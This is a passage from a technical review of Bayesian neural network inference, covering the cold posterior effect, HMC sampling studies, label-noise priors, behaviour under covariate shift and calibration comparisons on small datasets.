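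Harvey and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood term by D/N, as if the dataset had been copied until there were as many examples as weights. As D grows, the variance v then approaches a limit below the prior variance. In a regression with 20 examples and 1,024 features, the ordinary ELBO gave intervals that were too wide, while the modified ELBO came close to the exact posterior near the data but was overconfident far from the data. In the example with 99 measurements and unit noise, the modified ELBO gives a variance of 0.5 in every direction, whereas the exact variance is 0.01 along the data and 1 in the other directions. The change stops the return to the prior, but the averaging proof no longer applies because it requires the likelihood to count each observation once.

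## Sampling experiments: what remains when inference is nearly exact

Poor uncertainty estimates from mean-field VI or MAP training may come from the approximation or from the model itself. An accurate sampler rules out the approximation as the cause, so any remaining miscalibration must come from the prior or the likelihood.

Varying the temperature T also tests the prior and likelihood. If both are correct, no forecast has a better expected NLL than the exact posterior at T = 1. A cold posterior (T < 1) can still predict better on one dataset if the true function happens to suit it. But if an accurate sampler consistently predicts better at T < 1 across many problems, the prior or likelihood is wrong.

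### Cold posteriors in two standard networks

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, made this comparison with two networks. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained a smaller text network, the CNN-LSTM, on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to tell positive from negative. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with a scale of 1.

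HMC needs the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which was too slow for these networks. Wenzel and colleagues instead used stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. In its simplest form, each step is

w ← w + (ε/2) · (estimated gradient of the log posterior) + Gaussian noise of variance εT

where ε is the step size. At T = 0 the noise vanishes and this is ordinary training. At T = 1, with small steps and a long run, the weights it visits are approximately samples from the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues shrank the step size towards zero in repeated cycles to reduce the error, and kept one network from the end of each cycle. For CIFAR-10 this gave 27 networks to average.

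At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained normally. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and the advantage persisted down to T = 0.0001. ECE also improved. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Setting T = 0.01 is equivalent to counting every review 100 times, as if there were two million, and narrowing the prior scale from 1 to 0.1.

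Wenzel and colleagues also searched the earlier literature and knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. Several studies had cooled the posterior without emphasising it, at least one of them because of a programming mistake.

They then looked for a fault in the sampler. For small networks with one to three layers of ten units, they generated the data from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. SG-MCMC and HMC agreed closely, and both performed best at T = 1. On the large networks, changing the batch size did not remove the effect, and statistics with known values under correct sampling matched those values. This is good evidence against a gross sampling error, but results on small networks cannot establish that the same sampler explores a ResNet properly.

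Their test of the prior was more revealing. They drew ResNet-20 weights from the standard Gaussian prior, ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each random network, and averaged its class probabilities over all the images. Each network gave most of its probability to the same few classes whatever the image showed. The average over 100 such networks was close to uniform, so the prior looked misleadingly neutral, as in the earlier two-class example. Changing the prior variance did not help, since cooling improved predictions at every variance they tried. The best temperature also fell as they made a simpler network deeper or wider.

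### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at scale

HMC avoids the two main errors of SG-MCMC by using the full dataset for each gradient and by accepting or rejecting the end of each trajectory with a probability that corrects for the finite step size. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on nearly the same two networks, using 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. In ResNet-20, they replaced a layer type that makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch.

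Izmailov and colleagues present HMC as a measurement tool, not as a practical method. For CIFAR-10, they used 40,960 images and a prior variance of 1/5. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, and they ran three chains of 290 iterations. This took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 200 for the ordinary training run that Wenzel and colleagues used as a baseline.

The table compares HMC's predictions with those of methods that need less computation. The third column gives the share of test images on which each method chose the same class as HMC. For HMC itself, this column gives the agreement between one chain and the other two.

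| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Same class as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SG-MCMC without momentum | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |

HMC had the best accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. Its calibration was good but not the best. Ordinary training had the highest ECE and was very overconfident, while the other methods had similar ECEs. On CIFAR-10, HMC's nearly exact inference tended to be somewhat underconfident, and deep ensembles and mean-field VI were closer to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. By the averaging proof, this underconfidence is compatible with a correct model, because a single dataset tests only one true function.

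The prior scale had fairly little effect on the results. Very small variances hurt, but large ones did little harm, and every scale Izmailov and colleagues tried beat ordinary training. They suggest that under a wide prior nearly every sampled network is overconfident, but the networks' average prediction need not be, because the networks disagree. The networks disagreed this way on some test images, where one chain moved between probabilities near 1 and near 0 for the true class.

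The cold posterior effect largely disappeared. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL of all the temperatures tested, although slightly colder posteriors had a lower ECE. On CIFAR-10, the effect went away when the code of Wenzel and colleagues was rerun without data augmentation, which randomly flips or shifts the training images so that the network sees a slightly different version each time.

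Augmentation cannot explain the disagreement about film reviews, because neither study used it there. The studies used different samplers and different prior scales (1 for Wenzel and colleagues, about 0.16 for Izmailov and colleagues), and either difference could be responsible.

### Label noise and a prior on confidence

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that Bayesian networks assume too much label noise. Their clearest case is Gaussian process regression, where exact inference is possible at any temperature. The posterior at temperature T is the same as the ordinary posterior of a model whose prior variance and noise variance are both T times as large, so cooling is a way of assuming less noise. They generated 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them with the correct prior. The best temperature was 1 when they assumed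 the true noise standard deviation, below 1 when they assumed 1, and above 1 when they assumed 0.01.

Cooling corrects the width of these predictions but leaves the mean unchanged, so the predictions can still be inaccurate when data are scarce. Suppose an unknown quantity has a prior variance of 1, and the analyst assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 0.01. With 100 measurements, cooling to T = 0.01 makes the predicted variance match the actual error, which is almost as small as the correct model's. With two measurements, the best temperature is about 0.09. The predicted variance is then right on average, but the mean squared error for a new measurement is 0.123, compared with 0.015 for the correct model, because the assumed noise variance pulls the estimate a third of the way to zero.

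A classifier has no separate noise setting, so its assumptions about label noise are part of the function prior. Adlam and colleagues measure them as the probability that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. In a two-class example with a wide prior, this probability was 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01. The lower figure may be closer to the true rate for carefully checked benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. Adlam and colleagues also found a cold posterior effect in an infinitely wide network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the effect does not require finite width or a poorly mixing chain over weights.

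This argument supports cooling only when labels are reliable. For a small set of medical images on which experts often disagree, it would favour T = 1 or above.

If the problem is a wrong belief about label noise, a better prior should make cooling unnecessary. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* They first showed that changing the scale of a Gaussian prior was not enough. Networks drawn from the prior became more confident as the scale grew, but the posterior at T = 1 had low confidence at every scale. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior had confidence near 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

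They therefore put a prior on the predictions themselves. For predicted class probabilities ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K at a training image, the Dirichlet prior has

log p(ŷ) = (α − 1)(log ŷ₁ + … + log ŷ_K) + constant

With α below 1, a Dirichlet prior on the predicted class probabilities favours confident predictions without favouring any particular class. In a two-class problem with α = 0.5, a prediction of 99.9% has about 16 times the density of a prediction of 50%, and the density grows without limit as a prediction approaches certainty. Because weights can also grow without limit, applying this density to them gives a posterior with infinite total probability. Marek and colleagues attribute the numerical failures in an earlier attempt by Kapoor and colleagues to this problem, and cap the density in their own prior, DirClip.

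At T = 1, DirClip nearly matched the performance of a cold posterior while keeping a valid likelihood. A cooled likelihood is not a probability distribution over the classes. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, raising both to the power 10 (T = 0.1) gives a total of 0.35 instead of 1. Sampling with DirClip can be unstable, and Marek and colleagues sometimes had to start from an already trained network. The prior also encodes a belief about labels, not about the shape of the function, so it does not determine how quickly confidence should fall between a few scattered training examples.

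### Augmentation and curated labels

Marek and colleagues cite an explanation by Kapoor and colleagues (2022) for why data augmentation produces a cold posterior effect. The usual software divides the weight of one labelled image among all its augmented versions. This would do no harm if the network treated all versions as the same image, but to the extent that it treats them as different, each version counts as only a fraction of an observation.

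In the earlier two-class example with a uniform prior on class probabilities, one full label raises the prediction for its class from 50% to 67%. If ten versions share the label and the network treats them as unrelated, the prediction for each rises only to 52%. The posterior underfits, and cooling restores some of the label's lost weight.

*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) argues formally against the view that augmentation supplies more data and that cooling accounts for it. It derives valid treatments that average a network's outputs or probabilities over the versions of an image. According to Marek and colleagues, the cold posterior effect remained even with these treatments, so undercounting the augmented data cannot be the whole explanation.

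Laurence Aitchison proposed another explanation, based on how people assemble benchmarks. If a dataset keeps only images on which several labellers agree, its labels are cleaner than any one labeller's. Suppose a random labeller would call an ambiguous image a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. Three such labellers would all say "cat" 72.9% of the time and "dog" 0.1% of the time, so if the dataset keeps the image, its label is almost certainly "cat". The right likelihood is then the single-labeller probability cubed, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of one third to the single-labeller likelihood.

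Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested these ideas with the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues. Without data augmentation, T = 1 was close to the best temperature on the full training sets of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of about 73,000 photographed house numbers. Both datasets are curated, so ordinary curation did not produce the benefit of cooling. They then simulated extreme curation by labelling images with copies of a trained network and keeping only those on which all copies agreed. Cooling helped only when they also curated the test images this way.

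They also used a version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 human labels per image. Giving the likelihood the weight of only ten labels was enough to remove the benefit of cooling, so, contrary to the theory, the best temperature did not match the number of labellers. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also treats curation as only a partial explanation.

Augmentation and extreme curation can each produce a cold posterior effect, but neither is necessary. A laboratory with 50 unaugmented measurements has no reason to expect either problem, so the experiments that reduced the training set are more relevant to it.

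### What happens with fewer training examples

Two of these sampling studies varied the number of training examples. A bad prior should do more damage on smaller datasets, where the prior has more influence. Aitchison's theory predicts that the best temperature does not change with dataset size, because a random subset of a curated dataset is curated to the same degree.

| Study | Data and network | As the training set shrinks |
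|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | T = 1 deteriorates slowly; MAP training has a much worse NLL |
| Wenzel and colleagues | Film reviews, CNN-LSTM | T = 1 deteriorates faster than MAP training |
| Noci and colleagues | SVHN, ResNet-20, from 32,768 down to 4,096 images | Cooling helps more |
| Noci and colleagues | Handwritten digits (MNIST) and film reviews | Cooling helps more |
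| Noci and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Almost no benefit from cooling at any size |
| Noci and colleagues | Two overlapping clusters of points, one hidden layer of 20 units | Cooling helps more |

Noci and colleagues used the same number of gradient steps for every training size, so the smaller sets did not get shorter runs. They repeated the SVHN experiment with fewer steps and saw almost the same result. The best explanation is that the standard Gaussian prior is poor for some of these problems and that shrinking the dataset exposes this, though the results do not show that the prior is poor everywhere. The studies agree on both CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, which suggests that how well the prior suits the problem determines the outcome.

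In the experiment with two clusters, the best possible classifier is a straight line, and about 8% of points fall on the wrong side of it. The network can represent that line exactly, but with 32 training points, the averaged prediction at T = 1 had a more complicated boundary than the one at T = 0.01. Noci and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions, which would make the straight line improbable even though the prior includes it.

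This evidence has three weaknesses. Both studies used the same sampling code, and Noci and colleagues acknowledge that the code's accuracy remains uncertain even when all the diagnostics look right. Cooling also narrows the Gaussian prior, so some of its benefit on small datasets may come from a better prior scale rather than a sharper posterior. Finally, 4,096 images, though few for a ResNet, is not a small dataset for most laboratories. The two-cluster experiment is the closest of these to the 50-alloy setting, but it has only two inputs.

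Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, begins with little data. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors performed clearly better in reinforcement learning on a set of simple video games. It also cites a proof that temperature does not affect predictive performance, but one of the proof's conditions is a large sample.

The inference method can also create the cold posterior effect. Cheng and colleagues trained networks without augmentation on three image benchmarks at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Cooling greatly helped mean-field VI, as expected from its excess variance in well-determined directions, but made little difference to ensembles trained with a force that keeps their members' weights apart. So when a Bayesian network appears to need a cold posterior, the prior is a plausible cause only if the inference was accurate.

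### Small regression datasets

Networks for small tabular datasets have hundreds or thousands of weights instead of millions, so accurate sampling takes much less computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on five UCI regression datasets, four of which have roughly 300 to 1,000 examples. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted both a mean and a standard deviation. Over 20 random splits of each dataset, HMC matched or beat the other methods in NLL, often by a wide margin. On the Boston housing data, its average error was slightly larger than that of two Bayesian methods that need less computation, but its NLL was much better, so its uncertainty estimates were more useful.

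Sommer and colleagues' Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles make such sampling faster. The method first trains a deep ensemble, then starts one sampling chain from each member. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to settle and adjust its step size, then 10,000 more to collect samples. The method omits the accept-or-reject step of HMC, so the samples have a small bias that depends on the step size. The fixed number of steps makes the running time predictable.

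Sommer and colleagues compared this method with the deep ensemble it started from, and with an older method that also starts from a deep ensemble but samples with NUTS, an automatic variant of HMC. All three used networks with two hidden layers of 16 units, and both samplers used a Gaussian prior with a scale of 1. The table gives averages over three splits. NLL can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.

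| Dataset | NLL, deep ensemble | NLL, NUTS | NLL, microcanonical | Error, deep ensemble | Error, NUTS | Error, microcanonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | −1.623 | −2.674 | −2.859 | 0.081 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Energy | −1.227 | −2.072 | −2.300 | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Concrete | 0.072 | −0.301 | −0.336 | 0.304 | 0.273 | 0.250 |
| Airfoil | −0.024 | −0.558 | −0.612 | 0.309 | 0.214 | 0.206 |
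| Bikesharing | −0.390 | −0.625 | −0.645 | 0.251 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| Protein | 1.024 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.703 | 0.702 |

Sampling had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble on every dataset, partly because its errors were smaller. If each method's predicted error size were constant and correct, reducing the root-mean-square error from a to b would lower the NLL by log(a/b). The microcanonical method lowered the NLL by 0.18 to 0.34 more than this on five of the six datasets, and by about 0.19 less on the energy data.

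The yacht data, with only 308 examples, give the clearest evidence about uncertainty estimates. The NUTS ensemble had a slightly larger error than the deep ensemble but an NLL more than 1 lower, so it must have estimated the size of its errors better. This could reflect better averaging over functions, better estimates of noise that varies with the input, or both.

Sampling also seems to help most where a single trained network is worst. On the ionosphere classification data, with 351 examples, single networks had an average NLL of 0.404 and the deep ensemble had 0.309. A single sampling chain reached 0.168, and averaging several chains improved this only to 0.167. On a larger image dataset, averaging chains lowered the NLL of a small network from 0.684 to 0.430, so one chain did not explore enough.

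Coverage gives a more direct check of calibration. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) measured it for a regression network with 752 weights on five splits of the data. Central 90% intervals from NUTS contained 91% of the test outcomes, and those from four newer samplers contained 89% to 92%. The standard errors were 2 to 3 percentage points, so all of these figures are consistent with perfect calibration.

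This result is evidence against the general claim that Bayesian networks are badly calibrated. But it measures only coverage of noisy outcomes on in-distribution inputs, and good coverage there can hide epistemic uncertainty that is too small.

### Inputs that never vary in training

Accurate sampling failed most clearly on shifted inputs. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, Izmailov and colleagues found HMC less accurate than deep ensembles, SG-MCMC and mean-field VI (last column of the earlier table). At high corruption intensities, even a single ordinarily trained network was more accurate than HMC. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In its most striking example, HMC had 44% accuracy on pixelated CIFAR-10 images and MAP training had 69%, although HMC was more than five percentage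 points better on clean images.

The explanation starts with pixels that never change. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is zero. The weights that connect a corner pixel to the first hidden layer always multiply zero and cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats each weight as independent, the posterior factorises:

p(w | D) = p(corner weight) · p(all other weights | D)

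If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the likelihood does not depend on the weight attached to it, so that weight keeps exactly its prior distribution however many images the training set has. The weight affects predictions when the corner pixel of a test image is not black.

Suppose a test image has 100 corner and edge pixels with a value of 0.5 that were always zero in training. With a prior scale of 1, these pixels add a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 5 to the input of every first-layer unit, and this number differs between posterior samples. Averaging over the samples does not cancel the effect. A ReLU unit whose input was −1 previously output zero, but its average output is now about 1.5. The later layers were never fitted to such values.

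MAP training does not have this problem. The likelihood does not depend on the corner weights, so only the penalty on squared weights affects them, and it sets them to zero. The network's output then does not depend on the corner pixels. MAP training gets this benefit by accident, because it keeps only the most probable weights, whereas exact averaging uses the full width of the same prior.

Dead pixels are the simplest case. If any combination of inputs is zero across the training set, such as the difference between two pixels that are always equal, the matching combination of first-layer weights also keeps its prior distribution. Such combinations always exist when there are more inputs than examples. Fifty images of 784 pixels leave at least 734 directions in which every image is zero, and a new image from the same source will usually have some component in them. With few data, part of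 this problem can therefore occur even when the source of the images does not change.

The experiments covered many kinds of shift, and the ranking of methods varied among them. On corrupted MNIST digits, a Bayesian convolutional network with a heavier-tailed prior did no better than random guessing on foggy or brightened images, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the convolutional Bayesian networks were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP training. On a different set of natural photographs, the Bayesian network still beat MAP training, though not the deep ensemble. A cold posterior at T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but gave worse results on other corruptions.

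These results are consistent with the averaging proof. Under an independent Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to be informative as a central one, and its effect may be large. If that were true, the model should be very uncertain about an image with bright corners. In these tests the corners carry no information about the digit, so the prior is wrong in a way that more training data of the original kind cannot correct. One remedy is a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary.

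### How exact the sampling was

Inference in these studies is nearly exact only if the chains ran long enough to converge. The usual diagnostic, R̂, compares the variance of a quantity across chains with its variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if all the chains explore the same distribution and larger if they are stuck in different places.

Izmailov and colleagues computed the R-hat convergence diagnostic for both the predictions and the weights of their large networks. For the predicted probabilities on test data, 98% of the values on the film reviews and about 91% on CIFAR-10 were below 1.1. Most weights also had small values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over weights. Smaller networks show the same pattern. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports reasonably good mixing for the outputs and weaker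 mixing for the weights, and changes that improved the weight diagnostics made no appreciable difference to the predictions.

A chain can fail to mix in weight space without harm if it misses only reorderings of the hidden units, because these compute the same functions. Missing weight settings that compute different functions is harmful, and comparing chains cannot detect a region that all of them miss. For these networks, "exact" can mean at most that the averaged predictions have stabilized at the inputs that were checked, not that the chains have sampled the posterior over weights.

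Disagreement between HMC chains is a rough measure of the remaining error. One chain chose the same class as the other two on 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the deep ensemble agreed with HMC on 91.5%. A gap of 25 percentage points on pixelated images is far too large to attribute to this error, but small differences in accuracy or ECE between HMC and a method that needs less compute could easily come from it. The chains agreed on only 86% of corrupted images, so the approximation to the exact posterior is less certain away from the training data.

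## Comparisons of methods when training examples are few

Few people run HMC to convergence to make predictions from 50 or 500 examples. Most use methods that take less computation, and any errors in the prior, the likelihood and the approximation then appear together. Two studies from 2026 vary the number of training examples, and in both, the ordinary ELBO gave worse calibration than a modified objective.

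### Training sets from 60 images upwards

In *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Kim (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on random subsets of MNIST. The smallest subset had 60 images, about six per digit, and the largest had 59,400. The network has 2.8 million weights, or about 47,000 per image in the smallest subset.

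Kim compared mean-field VI with a score-based version. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density with respect to the weights. The score-based method draws weights from the current approximation q and adjusts q until its score at those weights is close to the posterior's, with a penalty for changing q too much at once. The two methods had similar test errors at every training size, but the score-based one had lower ECE and NLL.

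For a Gaussian posterior with covariance Σ, Kim's new objective and the ELBO have the same solution. Matching the scores one weight at a time is a linear regression with slope (Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, so the best variance for weight j is 1/(Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, which also maximises the ELBO. The improvement that Kim credits to the new objective must therefore come from the non-Gaussian shape of the posterior or from the optimisation. Optimisation is a strong candidate because Kim used batches of 128 images and at most 100 passes through the data, so with 60 images ordinary mean-field VI could take only about 100 steps. Kim also used the remaining 59,940 images to decide when to stop training, which would not be possible for a laboratory with only 60 labels.

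In the second experiment, Kim fine-tuned two large pretrained image networks on photographs of pets, flowers, aircraft and textures, with the prior centred on the pretrained weights. Kim also added three methods to the comparison: the Laplace approximation, SG-MCMC without momentum, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results. The score-based method had the lowest ECE in all eight combinations of network and dataset, and the lowest NLL in six. The order of the other methods depended on the network. On the flower photographs, mean-field VI had a lower ECE than the Laplace approximation with one network (0.070 against 0.088) but a higher one with the other (0.158 against 0.037).

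These ECE values are not comparable with those from other studies. Kim's formula averages over the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, so with the 47 texture classes it cannot exceed about 0.04. The reported values reach 0.75, so they are probably percentages. Kim also divided the training loss by a temperature of 10⁻⁶, which makes the likelihood extremely sharp, so these experiments do not test the ordinary posterior at T = 1. Kim reports no ECE or NLL for the ordinarily trained networks, so we can't tell whether any of the Bayesian methods improved either measure.

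### Fine-tuning on 100 to 50,000 labels

Harvey and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks, on training sets as small as 100 images. For each size, they drew three random training sets with equal numbers per class. Their main prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights, except for the output layer, where it is centred on zero. They compared six methods. One was MAP training with settings chosen by Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next one. Another was a Laplace method that chose its settings by grid search and performed much like tuned MAP training. The other four were:

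- MAP training, with the learning rate and the prior variances chosen from 144 combinations on a held-out fifth of the training set, then retrained on all of it
- a Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance, which learns the prior variances by maximising an estimate of the marginal likelihood
- the ordinary ELBO, with one shared variance for all weights
- their modified ELBO, which multiplies the log-likelihood by the number of weights per training example

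The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 for one of the networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny. ECE is in percentage points, and a dash means the figure was not reported.

| Method | NLL, 100 images | NLL, 1,000 | NLL, 50,000 | ECE, 100 images | ECE, 1,000 | ECE, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP training, tuned | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.07 | – | – | – |
| Laplace | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 37.5 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
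| Ordinary ELBO | – | – | – | 59.7 | 43.9 | 1.6 |
| Modified ELBO | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The three methods with a reported ECE differ by less than two percentage points when trained on the full dataset of 50,000 images, but by more than 50 points when trained on 100 images.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but accuracy limits how much of it can come from overconfidence. In any confidence bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so overconfidence can contribute at most the overall error rate. With 100 images, the Laplace approximation had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 37.5 points, so at least 18 of those points came from underconfidence.

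The case is even clearer with another network, ResNet-50. At 100 images, the Laplace approximation had an NLL of 2.30, which is log 10, the score for giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Its accuracy was 35.0%, and its ECE was 25.0, exactly the gap between that accuracy and the 10% confidence of a uniform prediction. The network ranked the classes better than chance, but its probabilities were almost uniform. On 510 photographs of flowers in 102 classes, its NLL was 4.62, which is log 102.

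The ordinary ELBO probably failed in the same way. The fit with 28.6% accuracy mentioned earlier was a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 images. The lowest ECE in the three runs at that size was 18.6, which is again what a confidence of 10% would give at that accuracy. If the probabilities stay flat while accuracy improves with more data, ECE rises, as it did for ResNet-50, from 24.9 at 100 images to 43.5 at 10,000.

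Whether the Laplace approximation failed depended on the prior. When Harvey and colleagues centred the prior for all the weights of ResNet-50 on zero, the Laplace approximation's NLL with 100 images was 1.05, close to the 0.97 of MAP training with the same prior. This is probably because a prior centred on zero needs a fairly large variance to accommodate the pretrained weights. When the prior is centred on the pretrained weights, the marginal likelihood can favour very small variances, which hold the output layer near zero and so give every class nearly the same score.

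MAP training was hard to beat, although at the smallest size it had only 20 validation images to choose among 144 settings. With 100 images, the modified ELBO had a lower NLL than MAP training on a vision transformer (0.36 against 0.46), but MAP training was slightly better on the other two networks. The modified ELBO behaves much like MAP training with a learned weight decay, because with millions of weights and 100 images it counts every label at least 10,000 times and leaves little spread in the posterior. Its main advantage is speed, as choosing the settings for ResNet-50 on 50,000 images took 2.2 hours instead of 88.5.

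Harvey and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to sort news articles into four topics. With 400 articles, the modified ELBO reached 87.8% accuracy, MAP training 85.1% and the Laplace approximation 84.2%. The reported NLLs for this task can't be on the usual scale. MAP training has a reported NLL of 0.03 at an error rate of 10.6%, but that error rate implies an NLL of at least 0.07, because the model gives the right class a probability of at most 50% on each misclassified article, which means an NLL of at least 0.69 for that article.

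Both fine-tuning studies used weights pretrained on more than a million other images, so we can infer little from their results about a network trained from scratch, as one for 50 alloys usually would be.

### Bayesian networks against recalibration

An alternative to Bayesian inference is to train an ordinary network and then correct its probabilities using held-out labelled examples. *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty* (Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya, 2022) compares the two approaches on 20 tabular datasets from the UCI repository, with 194 to 35,000 examples each, and on one simulated dataset. It turns every task into a two-class problem and uses a very small network, with two hidden layers of four ReLU units.

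The comparison included three corrections. Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, passes the network's score through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters. Beta calibration uses a more flexible curve. Isotonic calibration fits any non-decreasing step function, so it can follow any monotone distortion but needs more examples.

The Bayesian network used variational inference with a Gaussian that, unlike a mean-field one, allows some correlations between weights. Its flat prior treated all weight values as equally plausible. In directions where changing the weights does not affect the likelihood, neither the data nor this prior limits them, so the exact posterior is not a proper distribution. The number of training passes, which Borgohain and colleagues chose on validation data, must have limited the weights instead.

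The table gives the test NLL for the seven datasets with at most 1,000 examples. The lowest value in each row is in bold.

| Dataset | Examples | Uncorrected | Beta | Isotonic | Logistic | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer recurrence | 194 | 0.585 | 0.614 | 1.778 | 0.595 | **0.542** |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.385 | 0.311 | 0.335 | **0.309** | 0.330 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 0.080 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.176 | **0.071** |
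| Balance scale | 625 | 0.098 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.089 | **0.069** |
| Credit approval | 653 | 0.491 | 0.523 | 0.898 | **0.438** | 0.458 |
| Vehicle | 946 | 0.108 | 0.332 | 0.310 | 0.391 | **0.092** |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.525 | **0.517** | 0.533 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

The Bayesian neural network beat the uncorrected network on six of the seven datasets and had the lowest NLL on four. Recalibration often made things worse. All three corrections roughly tripled the NLL on the vehicle data, as did isotonic calibration on the cancer recurrence data. With few calibration examples, the step function fitted by isotonic calibration can assign probabilities close to 0 or 1, and a single patient with the opposite outcome then greatly increases the NLL.

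Across all the datasets, the Bayesian network had the best average rank (2.10 out of 5), followed by beta calibration (2.67) and the uncorrected network (2.76). Borgohain and colleagues found that the Bayesian network's advantage was statistically significant only against isotonic calibration.

Even this lead comes partly from three datasets on which the ordinary network learned nothing. On the image segmentation data, the positive class makes up one seventh of the cases, and the ordinary network's NLL was 0.410, exactly what a forecaster would get by always predicting that rate. The same happened on one set of handwritten digits (0.325, for a class with a tenth of the cases) and on the satellite images (0.549). With four ReLU units per layer, all the units can get stuck at zero, and no recalibration can repair that. Without these three datasets, the average rank is 2.3 for the Bayesian network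 and 2.4 for beta calibration. Borgohain and colleagues call the Bayesian network "competitive", which is a fair description.

### Coverage with 80 training points

An approximation can score well on test data without being close to the exact posterior. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) compared ten methods with HMC on problems small enough to plot. They gave every Bayesian method the same prior, with a scale of 1, and the true noise level. They ran each method from 20 random starts and kept the run with the best validation likelihood.

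The first regression task had 80 training inputs, all between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4. The true function was 0.1x³, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. HMC's predictions were very uncertain in the gap between the two ranges, and its 95% intervals had an average width of 3.09. Probabilistic backpropagation, which updates an independent Gaussian for each weight one example at a time, gave intervals with an average width of 2.01. The noise alone accounts for 1.96, so these intervals included almost no epistemic uncertainty. Its NLL was still better than HMC's, at 0.25 against 0.42.

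The test could not penalise this method's overconfidence. The method's root-mean-square error was 0.12, far below the noise level, so the test values evidently had no noise added to them. Every method's intervals allowed for noise, so they contained all 200 test values, and the narrowest intervals got the best likelihood. The function was also so smooth that a method with no uncertainty in the gap happened to predict it correctly. Yao and colleagues conclude that test likelihood and coverage conflate whether the model suits the data with whether the inference is accurate.

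The second task used a wavier function for which the prior's uncertainty was about right. Two of the 82 training points lay in the middle third of the input range, while the 200 test inputs covered the whole range evenly. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which alone gives intervals 0.78 wide.

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | Root-mean-square error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
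| HMC | 86% | 1.79 | 0.85 | 1.40 |
| SG-MCMC with momentum | 86% | 2.62 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Ensemble of 500 networks | 84% | 1.50 | 0.90 | 6.65 |
| SG-MCMC without momentum | 75% | 1.37 | 0.86 | 3.60 |
| Variational, correlated within layers | 64% | 1.47 | 1.70 | 26.69 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60% | 1.64 | 1.45 | 5.99 |
| Mean-field VI | 46% | 1.67 | 2.33 | 41.12 |
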